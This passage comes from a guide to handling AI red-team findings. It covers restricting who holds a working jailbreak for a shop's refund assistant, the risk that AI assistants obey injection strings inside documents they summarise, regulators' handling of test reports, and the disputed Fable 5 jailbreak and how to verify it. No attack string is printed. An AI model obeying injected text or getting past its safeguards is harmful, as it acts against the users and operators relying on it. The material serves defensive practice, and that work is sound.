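Some testers put everything in one file. Redfox's template ends with an appendix of raw payloads (the text of the attacks) and tool output, and its sample finding also includes the attack in the main text. With a single file, the engineer has only one document to open, and anyone who doubts a claim can check the evidence. cph-sec insists on including the exact string in the technical part because a prompt can work in one interface and fail in another.

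Separate documents can also contradict each other. The annex might record that a reworded prompt still works while the directors' copy reports a clean retest. To prevent this, both documents should carry the same finding number, test dates and counts, and one person should compare them before either goes out. If a later retest changes the result, the directors need a corrected entry.

A single document is acceptable if everyone who will receive it is allowed to see the annex. In a very small shop, for example, the owner might also maintain the assistant and wouldn't need two reports. A single document is also acceptable if the grading already lets the whole security team share the strings, though the limits on customers' details and dangerous output still apply.

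Putting the working prompt in an appendix to the executive report isn't acceptable for the refund finding while the attack still works, because the shop's directors will pass their copy on. A password on the appendix would help a little, but people tend to send the password along with the document.

The ECB's rules for financial firms combine the two approaches. The testers write a full technical report that includes a plain-language summary for the board, which keeps the claims next to the evidence. The firm then prepares a separate summary without detailed technical information. A red team can do the same by using the plain-language summary as a first draft of the executive report. The draft still has to go through the whole removal procedure, because its author wrote it as part of a report that contains the attack string.

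## Controlling who holds the annex

Anyone can forward the directors' version of SHOP-014 without giving away the refund trick. The annex is riskier to share because it points to a file containing the attack string and a reworded version that still gets past the filter. Somebody at the shop has to know where every copy of that file is until the date check is in place on 4 December.

### The procedure

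1. Name a custodian, who approves each recipient and keeps a register of the copies. The shop chooses its head of security and names a deputy for holidays. An outside tester would be a poor choice because the contract will end before the risk does.
2. List the recipients by task, and write the task beside each name. The shop's list has five people: the custodian, the deputy, the tester, the engineer who maintains the filter and a security contact at the model's developer. The engineer who writes the date check isn't on it, because that job doesn't require the string.
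3. Label the document on every page. The label for the text file should go in its name, since an extra line inside the file might end up in the test.
4. Store the file where the system logs who opens it, and give each person their own account. Somebody also has to read the log. If forty administrators can open the folder, the shop has forty more recipients than its list shows.
5. Set a review date. The shop picks 11 December, a week after the repair is due. The custodian then removes anyone whose task is over and checks whether the finding still deserves its grade. A leak or a new version of the model should bring the review forward.
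6. Record destruction or release. Each recipient confirms that they have deleted their copy, and the custodian enters the date. If the shop later releases the string, the register should show who approved that and which text they released.

### What the TLP labels mean

Security teams already have a standard set of labels for the third step, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, released the current version, 2.0, in 2022, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Traffic Light Protocol*. TLP has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

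| Label | Who may have the information | Use for the refund finding |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only; in a meeting, the people present | The annex and the file with the string |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The executive report |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know | A warning to a security firm that protects other shops |
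| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | The attack pattern, for other retailers |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public summary |

Plain AMBER is easy to misuse because it lets recipients share material with their "clients", which FIRST defines as people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. If the shop sends its annex to a security contractor as AMBER, the contractor may pass the string to any other customer who needs it for protection. Material marked GREEN can also spread further than the sender intends, because "community" means the whole cybersecurity field unless the sender defines it.

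Under AMBER+STRICT, directors can't send the executive report to an outside lawyer or insurer, but the red-team firm can give permission in advance with a line on the report's first page.

RED is a better choice than AMBER+STRICT for the refund string, provided the custodian answers requests the same day. Marking the annex AMBER+STRICT too would speed up the repair, because the filter engineer could show the string to a colleague without asking, but the custodian would lose track of who had it.

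These labels don't stop anyone from copying a file. FIRST states that TLP is not a formal classification scheme and was not designed to set handling or encryption rules. Anyone with access to a folder can open a RED document stored in it. The labels also have no expiry date, and a recipient who has never heard of TLP won't know what RED means. FIRST makes the sender responsible for making sure recipients understand the label and can follow it.

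TLP labels aren't meant to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a public body can't refuse a request for the annex just because its pages are marked RED. The sender may add restrictions, which the protocol requires recipients to follow. For example, the shop could write "TLP:RED. Do not paste into any AI tool. Delete by 11 December." It needs a contract if it wants a legal remedy when someone ignores those restrictions.

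### Why each extra recipient matters

Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the string while they hold it. The chance that at least one of n recipients leaks it is then 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 5% for the five people on the shop's list, and about 45% if the custodian posts the file to an engineering channel with 60 members.

The result depends heavily on the invented number:

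| Chance that each recipient leaks | 5 recipients | 20 recipients | 60 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |

Real leaks are often connected. If 60 people open the file from one folder, and the main danger is that somebody makes the folder public, they mostly share a single risk. If each person's chance of leaking the file stays at 1%, the chance of at least one leak could then be as low as 1%. It can't exceed 60%, the sum of the individual chances, no matter how the leaks are related. People may also take less care of a file that 59 others have, which would raise each person's chance above 1%.

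The risk of a leak also grows the longer people keep the string. If the 1% is a yearly figure, five people who keep it for three years have a 14% chance of at least one leak. Deleting old copies therefore reduces the risk in much the same way as having fewer recipients.

Microsoft has faced this problem on a much larger scale with its Active Protections Program, which gives security companies early details of software flaws so they can prepare defences. Red Hot Cyber (2025) put the number of partners at about 100. At the invented rate of 1% per partner, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%, and each partner is a company with many employees.

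In July 2025 attackers broke into more than 400 systems through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, Microsoft had notified partners about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and the attacks began as early as 7 July. The timing raises the suspicion that a partner leaked the information, but the attackers may have had another source, since a researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May.

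According to Paganini (2025) in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, Microsoft then decided that partners in countries that require them to report flaws to the government would get a general written description instead of working exploit code. The description will arrive at the same time as the patch, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*.

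Microsoft expelled a partner in 2012 for disclosing exploit code, but an expulsion can't undo a leak. Withholding the code from a partner prevents that partner from leaking it, though that partner's customers may get protection later. The shop could treat other retailers the same way, by describing the attack pattern to them and sharing the string only with the people on its list.

### Encryption, view-only access and marked copies

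Only someone with the key can read an encrypted file. Encryption therefore protects the string if an engineer loses a laptop or emails the file to the wrong person, as long as the key is kept separate from the file. It does not protect copies that a recipient pastes elsewhere after opening the file. The custodian and the deputy should both be able to recover the key, because losing it would make the evidence unreadable.

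View-only access lets people read a document on screen but not download or print it. This works fairly well for a 200-page report, but a reader can photograph a short jailbreak or type it out in a few minutes. View-only access also hinders engineers, who have to send the exact text to the assistant. The shop can partly solve this with a small program that fetches the jailbreak, runs the test and shows only the result. An engineer who needs to work out why the filter failed will still have to read the jailbreak.

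If each recipient's copy is marked slightly differently, the custodian can compare a copy that turns up on a forum with the register and see whose it was. Recipients who know this may be more careful. But the marks are usually in the layout or the text around the prompt, so they don't identify a leaker who copies only the prompt.

The prompt itself can be marked by changing a word or punctuation mark in each recipient's copy, but a change may stop the attack from working, so the tester would have to measure the success rate of every version. Two recipients who compare their copies can also find the differences. A mark shows which copy leaked, but someone may have stolen that copy from the recipient, so the custodian should check the access log before accusing anyone.

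### How strings escape in ordinary work

An engineer at the shop who would never post the string on a forum might well paste it into a bug tracker ticket so that a colleague can see the problem. The tracker then emails the ticket to everyone who follows the project. Deleting the text later doesn't recall those emails, and the tracker may keep the old version in its history. The ticket should contain only the finding number and the attack pattern.

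A prompt posted in a group chat is also available to anyone who joins later, and phone notifications may show its first few lines on a locked screen. Slide decks spread because people reuse old slides, so a presenter who wants a dramatic example should show the counts instead of the prompt.

Test repositories are harder to clean. Deleting a string from the current code leaves it in earlier versions, and other people may already have copied the whole repository. Automated tests can also print the string in their logs when they fail. Even if a test fetches the string from the restricted file, somebody should make the test fail on purpose and read its output.

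It is easy to forget that every test conversation leaves a transcript in the assistant's own records, which the shop's customer-service staff may be able to search. The tester should run the attack in a test copy with separate logs where possible, or ask the custodian to restrict the transcripts afterwards.

Consultants have a reason to keep the jailbreak prompts they find, because a prompt that worked on one client's system may be the best to try on the next, particularly if both clients use the same model. In *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, Miessler (2025) answers a critic, Disesdi Susanna Cox, who argued that testers who publish libraries of prompts endanger all their clients. Cox worries that an attacker can vary a published prompt until it works, and that no fix will stop every variation.

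Miessler replies that defenders need to see how attacks work, that imperfect defences still reduce risk, and that capable attackers can already automate the search for variations. He also says the testers he knows are careful not to publish prompts that worked on a client, though they may share the technique or category. He works in the field and is describing his friends, so his account doesn't show what other firms do.

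A client can use the contract to settle whether the consultant may keep the jailbreak strings. The strictest terms require the consultant to delete every string at the end of the job. The next client then gets a slightly worse test, and the consultant may have to rediscover the same attack. A reasonable compromise would let the consultant keep the attack pattern immediately, but use the string on other clients' systems only after the original client and the model's developer have finished their repairs. The consultant shouldn't publish the string or tell anyone where it worked without the original client's permission.

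### When an AI assistant reads the annex

An annex can also cause trouble without leaking. When someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a document, the model receives the request and the document's text together and has no built-in way to tell instructions from data. If the document contains an injection string, the assistant may follow the string instead of describing it.

A tester might write up the scam email that Bullwinkel and colleagues described and include the full email as evidence. If a manager later asks an AI office assistant for a summary of recent security work, the assistant could find the tester's file, read the injection string and show the manager the malicious link. This can happen even if the manager has never opened the file or doesn't know it exists, because such assistants can search whatever their user has permission to read.

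Often nothing will happen. The shop's refund string, for instance, should do little to an assistant that can't make payments. The risk grows with what the assistant can do. An assistant that only writes summaries might produce a misleading summary, while one that can send email or change files might act on the instructions.

Email filters, coding assistants and programs that sort support tickets may use language models, so the safest approach is to keep the jailbreak prompt away from anything that reads files automatically. The annex should contain a placeholder and a reference, and the prompt itself should stay in an encrypted file outside the folders that assistants can search. An assistant can then summarise the rest of the annex without receiving the prompt.

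Putting the string in quotation marks or adding a warning such as "do not follow these instructions" isn't enough to stop a model from following the string. The model processes the warning as more text and may not comply with it. Simple encoding isn't reliable either, since a model may be able to decode it. If the string contains a live link or email address, the tester should replace that with a harmless one they control, check that the attack still works, and record the change.

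Sometimes an AI tool has to read the string, for example when an automated judge scores the results. That tool should have no access to email, payments, private files or the internet, and a person should check its output before another program uses it. If an outside company runs the tool, it receives a copy of everything the tool reads and may keep that copy in its logs, so the custodian should add the company to the register or choose a tool that runs on the shop's own computers.

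### How financial regulators handle test reports

Banks have dealt with dangerous test reports for years. In the EU's TIBER-EU scheme and its UK counterpart, CBEST, testers attack live systems as real criminals would. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority use CBEST to test important firms.

Very few people know about a test while it is running. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) limits the information to five groups: the control team that manages the test, the firm's management body, the testers, the company that supplies intelligence about likely attackers, and the authority. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* usually allows one expert to know for each system under test. The firm's coordinator needs the regulator's approval to add anyone to the group or remove them, and must report any suspected breach of secrecy immediately.

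The secrecy is partly because defenders who expected an attack would be unusually alert, which would spoil the test. That reason no longer applies once the test ends, so an AI red team shouldn't use such short lists for the repair stage.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) widens access at that point by giving the detailed report to the people who have to improve the defences. The testers deliver their report to the control team within four weeks, and the control team passes it to the firm's defenders and the authority's test manager. The defenders write their own account, and then the testers and defenders go through the attack step by step.

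The ECB also requires testers to keep a register of every copy and its recipient, restrict access, label the report clearly and use a code name in place of the firm's name. It gives TLP:RED as an example of suitable handling. A code name would help the shop too, because someone who found a stray copy of the annex might not know which shop to target. The assistant's system instructions could still identify the shop, so they belong in a separate file.

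A regulator may not need its own copy of the evidence. The ECB lets the tested firm keep the report, but the firm must at least allow the test manager to read all of it on site. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires firms to remove technical evidence, such as command lines and server names, before they send the penetration test report to the regulator. The guide also tells firms to share documents unredacted "unless otherwise required", and the rule on technical evidence is presumably one such exception. Reading the full report on site lets the supervisor check more, but a redacted copy is easier to circulate inside the regulator.

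These redaction rules need an update for AI systems. The Bank's examples of sensitive details include server names and staff emails, and the ECB's include machine names and IP addresses. Someone following either list could leave a jailbreak in the report. The ECB's broader definition works better because it covers any information that people can readily use to attack the firm's systems.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022) requires financial firms' contracts with outside testers to cover the sound management of results, including how testers store, communicate and destroy them. The European Commission adds that testers must securely delete the passwords and keys they obtained, and must not disclose results without authorisation. The shop's contract could include similar terms that explicitly name the attack string.

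### Lawyers, auditors and deletion

Companies sometimes ask a lawyer to commission a test in the hope that legal privilege will keep the report out of court. Privilege generally protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, and in some countries it also covers documents prepared mainly for a lawsuit. The details vary a lot, so the shop needs to consult its own lawyer before the test begins.

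Copying a lawyer into an email or writing "privileged" on a routine engineering report usually isn't enough to make the document privileged. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a court can still ask whether the assistant paid late refunds. Sharing a privileged document too widely may weaken the claim of privilege, which is another reason to keep the list short. The shop should put legal advice in a separate document so that engineers can use the annex without asking a lawyer each time.

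The ECB's arrangement for test managers is a good model for auditors who have to repeat the test. The auditor can sit with the custodian, read the file, choose when to run the test and watch the results. Auditors generally have to keep records of their work, sometimes for years, so their notes should give the finding number, model version, counts and date, but not the jailbreak prompt. An auditor who must take a copy goes on the register like anyone else who holds one.

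If the shop expects a lawsuit or an investigation, it may have to preserve the annex, and deleting the string on schedule could look like destroying evidence. Privacy law may instead require deletion if the transcripts contain customers' details. The custodian should ask the lawyer about both before deleting anything and, if the law allows, remove customers' details from the copy the shop keeps.

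Another reason to keep one copy is that the engineers will need the old string to retest after a model update. On 11 December the other recipients can delete their copies while the custodian keeps one. Old backups may still contain the file, so the register should record when they expire. Once the last copy is gone, the shop can keep the attack pattern, the counts and the record of the repair for as long as they are useful.

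### The cost of too much control

If the custodian takes a week to approve access, the engineers can't retest the repair until then. If the board switches off the assistant's refunds in the meantime, each week of delay would cost the shop £900 in staff time. Delays may also lead engineers to save a private, unregistered copy the next time they get access. The custodian should record how long each request takes and, if the repair team regularly waits more than a day, give a second person the authority to approve access.

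Secrecy can also prevent other teams from learning from a finding. Suppose another team at the shop is building a telephone assistant that will also pay refunds. If only five people know about SHOP-014, that team may make the same mistake. The team doesn't need the string to avoid the mistake, so a short note labelled AMBER+STRICT could give every team the attack pattern and recommend the date check.

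UK regulators do something similar for the whole financial sector by combining anonymised findings from CBEST tests in a yearly report. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) says it is meant to make the lessons widely available. A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition added no new regulatory expectations, so firms can treat it as advice. In the EU, ECB rules let national authorities share anonymised findings with one another.

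Anonymising is harder for a company with only one chat assistant, because everyone will know which system the note describes. The shop can wait to send the note to other retailers until the date check works, but the telephone team should get it now, before they write their payment code.

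## How readers can check a finding without seeing the prompt

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models then on sale, after the US government learned of a jailbreak. Very few people outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government had seen the evidence, so most people had to rely on conflicting accounts of it. Officials called the jailbreak a threat to national security, while two outside experts who had seen the evidence thought it showed nothing unusually dangerous.

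### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners.

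Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and got it to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Their prompts were ordinary requests for help with code that contained security flaws. They described the results in a paper, and Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing.

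On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source at the company who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including people living in the United States and its own staff, access to either model without approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

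Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce".

### What each side said about the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on Saturday 13 June, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from the full hacking ability of Mythos, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government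 then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. He doubted that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could be anything but serious.

Senior officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

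Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In a statement reproduced in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the company said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It later reported that three less capable models had found all the flaws that Amazon's paper credits Fable 5 with finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

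Before the directive, Anthropic had privately given the paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. She saw ordinary defensive work in which people find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. In her view, removing the model's ability to do this would make it worse at defence. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she says that Anthropic is not paying her.

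Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said he had also reviewed the research. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*, he saw some valid findings but no unique capabilities that could justify such a strong reaction.

Moussouris's post is useful evidence, but it leaves gaps. She describes reading the paper but doesn't mention repeating its tests. She also describes scripts for testing repairs, but not the code that showed how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic disclosed two weeks later. Defenders also write such code to confirm that a flaw is real, so her conclusion may still be right. But a company director who had read only her post would not have known about the exploit code.

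Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and responses. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's paper more than 99% of the time, but doesn't give the number of attempts. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, which fits Moussouris's warning that a fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's agreement is some evidence for the safeguards, because the same department had imposed the controls, but the account of it comes from Anthropic.

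### What officials had read

The public record does not show which officials read Amazon's paper before the directive, or whether any of them had its tests repeated. Axios' sources say Amazon called officials on the Thursday night to share a report. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Politico's account that Amodei's arguments did not sway officials because they felt they had "proof". Anthropic says the directive gave no specifics and officials gave the company only verbal evidence.

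Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). In the reported exchange, he did not say whether CAISI had tested the jailbreak before the letter went out. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that this kind of letter didn't require them to.

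The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for the export limits. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the decision to a suspicion that a Chinese group had got into Mythos, although Anthropic says officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. A careful check of Amazon's paper could have shown whether the jailbreak was serious, but it would not have tested either other reason.

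### Public examples that settled nothing

The same week, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and published examples. He said he had obtained harmful material about cybersecurity and chemistry, and he also released what he described as the model's system instructions. Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, and it did not confirm that the instructions were genuine, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026).

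Readers could look at these examples but had no good way to check them. Anyone can edit a screenshot or pick the one alarming answer out of hundreds of dull ones. An answer may also be wrong, or be available in a textbook. Fable 5's safeguards also redirected some risky requests to a weaker model, so a posted answer might have come from that model and would then show little about Fable 5.

Publishing the evidence therefore doesn't spare anyone the work of testing it, and someone can do that work while the evidence stays secret.

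### Having an independent reviewer rerun the attack

Suppose one of the shop's directors suspects that the red-team firm exaggerated the refund finding to win more work, but is not on the list of people who may see the prompt. An independent reviewer can rerun the test from the restricted annex and report to the board.

1. The board and the red-team firm agree on a reviewer. If they can't agree, each chooses one, and both reviewers run the same test.
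2. The reviewer promises to keep the string secret, and the custodian adds the reviewer to the register. The shop promises in return that the reviewer may publish the conclusion whatever it turns out to be. If the shop could veto the conclusion, a favourable statement would mean very little.
3. The reviewer writes down the number of attempts and the scoring rule before starting.
4. The reviewer checks that the test copy matches the version in the annex, then runs both the string and the plain request. Watching the tester do it isn't enough, since a tester could quietly stop after a lucky run or use a different copy of the assistant.
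5. The reviewer signs a statement of what the test confirmed, what it failed to confirm and what it didn't cover.

The shop has added a filter since the original test, so the reviewer needs to run two tests. One uses the old version of the assistant, to check the original finding. The other uses the current version, to see whether the flaw is still open. The statement might read:

> On 20 November I ran the message from finding SHOP-014 in 20 new conversations on a test copy of assistant release 31. The assistant paid a late refund in 9 of them. It paid none in 20 conversations where I asked politely without the message. I then ran the reworded message with the shop's filter switched on, and the assistant paid a refund in 5 of 20 conversations. I counted a refund only when the test payment log showed one. I did not test the live assistant, other shops' assistants or the safety of customers'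 data. I did not check the estimate that the shop could lose £600,000. The shop pays my fee, which does not depend on the result. I have never worked for the red-team firm.

The engineer had 7 successes in 20 and the reviewer had 9, but chance easily produces a difference that small. The plausible range for 9 of 20 is about 26% to 66%, which overlaps most of the engineer's 18% to 57%. The director now has good reason to believe that the message works and that the filter doesn't stop the reworded one, though the exact rate is still uncertain.

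A result of 0 in 20 would also have been informative, because if the true rate were 35%, the chance of 20 failures would be 0.65^20, or about one in 5,500. The reviewer would then look for a difference between the two test copies before accusing anyone of making up the result.

The statement also shows the director what the reviewer has not confirmed. The £600,000 is still the shop's own estimate. Someone in the finance team can check it against the order records without seeing the string, and the reviewer may know nothing about refunds. For a finding about weapons, the board would need one reviewer to run the test and another to judge whether the answers are accurate, unless one person can do both.

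A reviewer's signature shows who vouches for a statement. If the signature is digital, readers can also detect whether anyone has changed the text since it was signed. A signature doesn't show that the reviewer was careful or honest, so readers also have to consider the reviewer's record and interests.

Moussouris's role shows how much the choice of reviewer matters. She helped write the international standards for handling vulnerability reports and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She is also unpaid, which removes one reason to favour Anthropic. But Anthropic chose her and supplied the paper. Kahn (2026) repeats in Fortune an unnamed source's claim that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that asking her had inflamed tensions. Her politics have no bearing on what the paper contains, but even a good review can't settle a dispute if one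 side doesn't believe the reviewer.

Readers can mistake other experts' signatures for confirmation of a finding. According to Kahn, about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read the paper. Many of them use other AI models at work, so they could speak from experience about what those models can do, but they could not confirm what Amazon's researchers had done.

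An independent test can be quick. The engineer's 20 conversations with the refund string took an hour and a quarter, less than the 90 minutes that Anthropic says it got. Amazon's technique took longer because it included several manual steps, but a prepared team could probably have repeated part of it in a day. The difficult part is having a reviewer, an agreement and a test copy ready before the emergency. MLCommons has made some of these preparations by keeping its full evidence in a store that authorised auditors can examine.

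### Comparing the result with other models

Confirming that a jailbreak works does not necessarily show that it makes anyone more dangerous. The reviewer can test for that added danger by comparing the model with others, much as the CJS scale does when it scores capability gain.

The reviewer first chooses a set of tasks and decides what counts as success. The jailbroken model and several other models that anyone can use then attempt the tasks. Each model should get the same number of attempts and the same amount of human help. The other models don't need a jailbreak if they respond to a plain request, because an attacker wouldn't need one either. For a model like Fable 5, the reviewer also has to confirm that the model wrote the answers itself and didn't pass the request to a weaker model.

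The choice of tasks can decide the result. Suppose a jailbroken coding model looks for flaws in twenty programs, ten with easy flaws and ten with hard ones. It finds all ten easy flaws and seven hard ones, while the best freely available model finds all ten easy flaws and one hard one. If the comparison included only the easy programs, both models would get a perfect score and the jailbreak would appear to add nothing.

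All eight of the other models in Anthropic's comparison, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. That is strong evidence that the demonstration itself gave attackers nothing new. The comparison's main weakness is that a task every model can do can't show whether the technique would also have unlocked the hacking ability that sets Mythos 5, the underlying model, apart. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. To test this, a reviewer would have to use the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and other models can't, and see whether Fable 5's safeguards held.

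The two sides were also comparing different things. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. Officials were worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic measured what this jailbreak had produced. Both could be right. If so, Anthropic's comparison would be a good reason not to panic over this technique, but it wouldn't show how long the safeguards would hold against others.

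A fair comparison would also report results for publicly known flaws and planted flaws separately. Moussouris says that Amazon's researchers used both open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted ones. A model may remember a publicly known flaw from its training data, so the planted flaws are a better test of whether it can find something new.

Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal to gain from the result, but it named the models, so anyone with the paper could repeat the work. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the signatories of the open letter reached a similar conclusion from their own use of other models. An evaluation by CAISI or a similar body, with the results for each model published, would be more convincing than either.

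A clean comparison shows that a jailbreak adds little danger, not that the result is safe, because all nine models might be able to help a criminal. The reviewer should also date the comparison, as with a CJS grade.

This check would be almost useless for the refund finding, because the shop would lose just as much if the same message worked on every other model. Comparing models helps when the harm comes from knowledge or skill that an attacker gains from the conversation, not from the assistant's power to make payments.

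### Fixing the text at a date with a hash

A reader may also worry that, if the developer disputes a finding, the tester could swap the prompt for a stronger one and claim it was the original. A cryptographic hash can rule this out without revealing the prompt.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The same file always gives the same code, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code, or to recover an unknown file from its code except by guessing.

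For the refund finding, the procedure would be:

1. The tester puts the attack string, the model version, the settings, the outputs and the counts into one file.
2. The tester adds a long random number, called a salt, and keeps it secret along with the file.
3. The tester calculates the hash of the file with the salt in it.
4. The shop prints the hash in the executive report and sends it to someone outside the company who will record the date, such as its accountant.
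5. If a dispute comes up later, the custodian shows the file to the reviewer, who calculates the hash again and compares it with the printed one.

The salt prevents a thief from guessing the message. Suppose the thief knows the attack pattern and can list ten million possible wordings. If the hash covered only the message, an ordinary laptop could check the whole list for a match in less than a minute. With a random 256-bit salt, the thief would also have to guess the salt, which has about 10^77 possible values.

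If the hashes match, the reviewer knows that the file existed in this form by the recorded date. The date is only as reliable as the person who recorded it, so the shop sends the hash to an outsider. A match doesn't show who wrote the prompt or whether it works. A tester could invent all 20 conversations, and the hash of the file containing them would still match.

A tester can also cheat by publishing many hashes and later opening only the one that turns out well. To prevent this, the tester should number every hash and let the reviewer open all of them.

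A file's hash can fail to match the printed one even if nobody has cheated, for example because a word processor changed the quotation marks. The custodian should therefore keep one untouched master file and work from copies. Copies marked differently for each recipient will also have different hashes, so the reviewer should check the master. If the custodian deletes the master or loses the salt, nobody can check anything against the printed hash.

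A hash might have cleared up a small confusion in June about which report people had read. When Anthropic replied to the directive, it could say only that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the government's decision. Moussouris read a third party's paper that Anthropic gave her, but The Atlantic described it as the White House's report. If Amazon had given everyone involved the hash of its file, each reader could have checked in seconds whether they had the same document. A matching hash would have confirmed it, but a different one would have been inconclusive, since saving the same paper twice can produce slightly different files.

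### Questions for a director

A director who can't see the evidence can still ask who has tested it, and should get specific answers to the following questions before acting.

- **Who has rerun the attack, apart from the person who reported it?** "An expert has looked at it" may mean only that someone read a paper. The director should ask for the number of attempts, the number of successes and the version of the system.
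- **Did everyone rely on the same evidence?** A developer, a reviewer and an official may each have a different document, or one of them may have heard about the finding only by telephone.
- **What did the reviewer not confirm?** If the signed statement has no such section, the director should ask for one.
- **Who chose the reviewer, and what does each party gain?** In the Fable case, Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, Anthropic was losing sales, and the administration was already in a legal dispute with the company. None of this makes any of them wrong, but it is a good reason to want a test by somebody else.
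- **Could an attacker get the same result elsewhere?** The answer should name the other models or tools and say how hard the test was.
- **Why is the evidence secret, and who could see it tomorrow?** There are good reasons to keep a working prompt from a board. It is much harder to justify keeping it from every independent reviewer.
- **What will it cost to act if the finding is false, and to wait if it is true?**

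A rough calculation can answer the last of these. If p is the chance that the finding is true, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would prevent, the board should act when p × L is greater than C. Switching off the assistant's refunds costs the shop £900 a week. Suppose that, if the finding is true, leaving them on would lose the shop £6,000 a week to late refunds. The board should then act if it thinks the finding is more than 15% likely to be true. Even the suspicious director should vote to switch off the refunds that day and let the reviewer test the finding afterwards.

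The same calculation is much harder for a model like Fable 5. The shutdown cut off all its users, including people repairing software, and nobody could reliably estimate how many attacks the shutdown might prevent. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thinks there was no jailbreak but still argues that Anthropic should have taken the model down when the government asked. On this view, officials deserve some deference when they claim an emergency, and people need to examine their claims afterwards.

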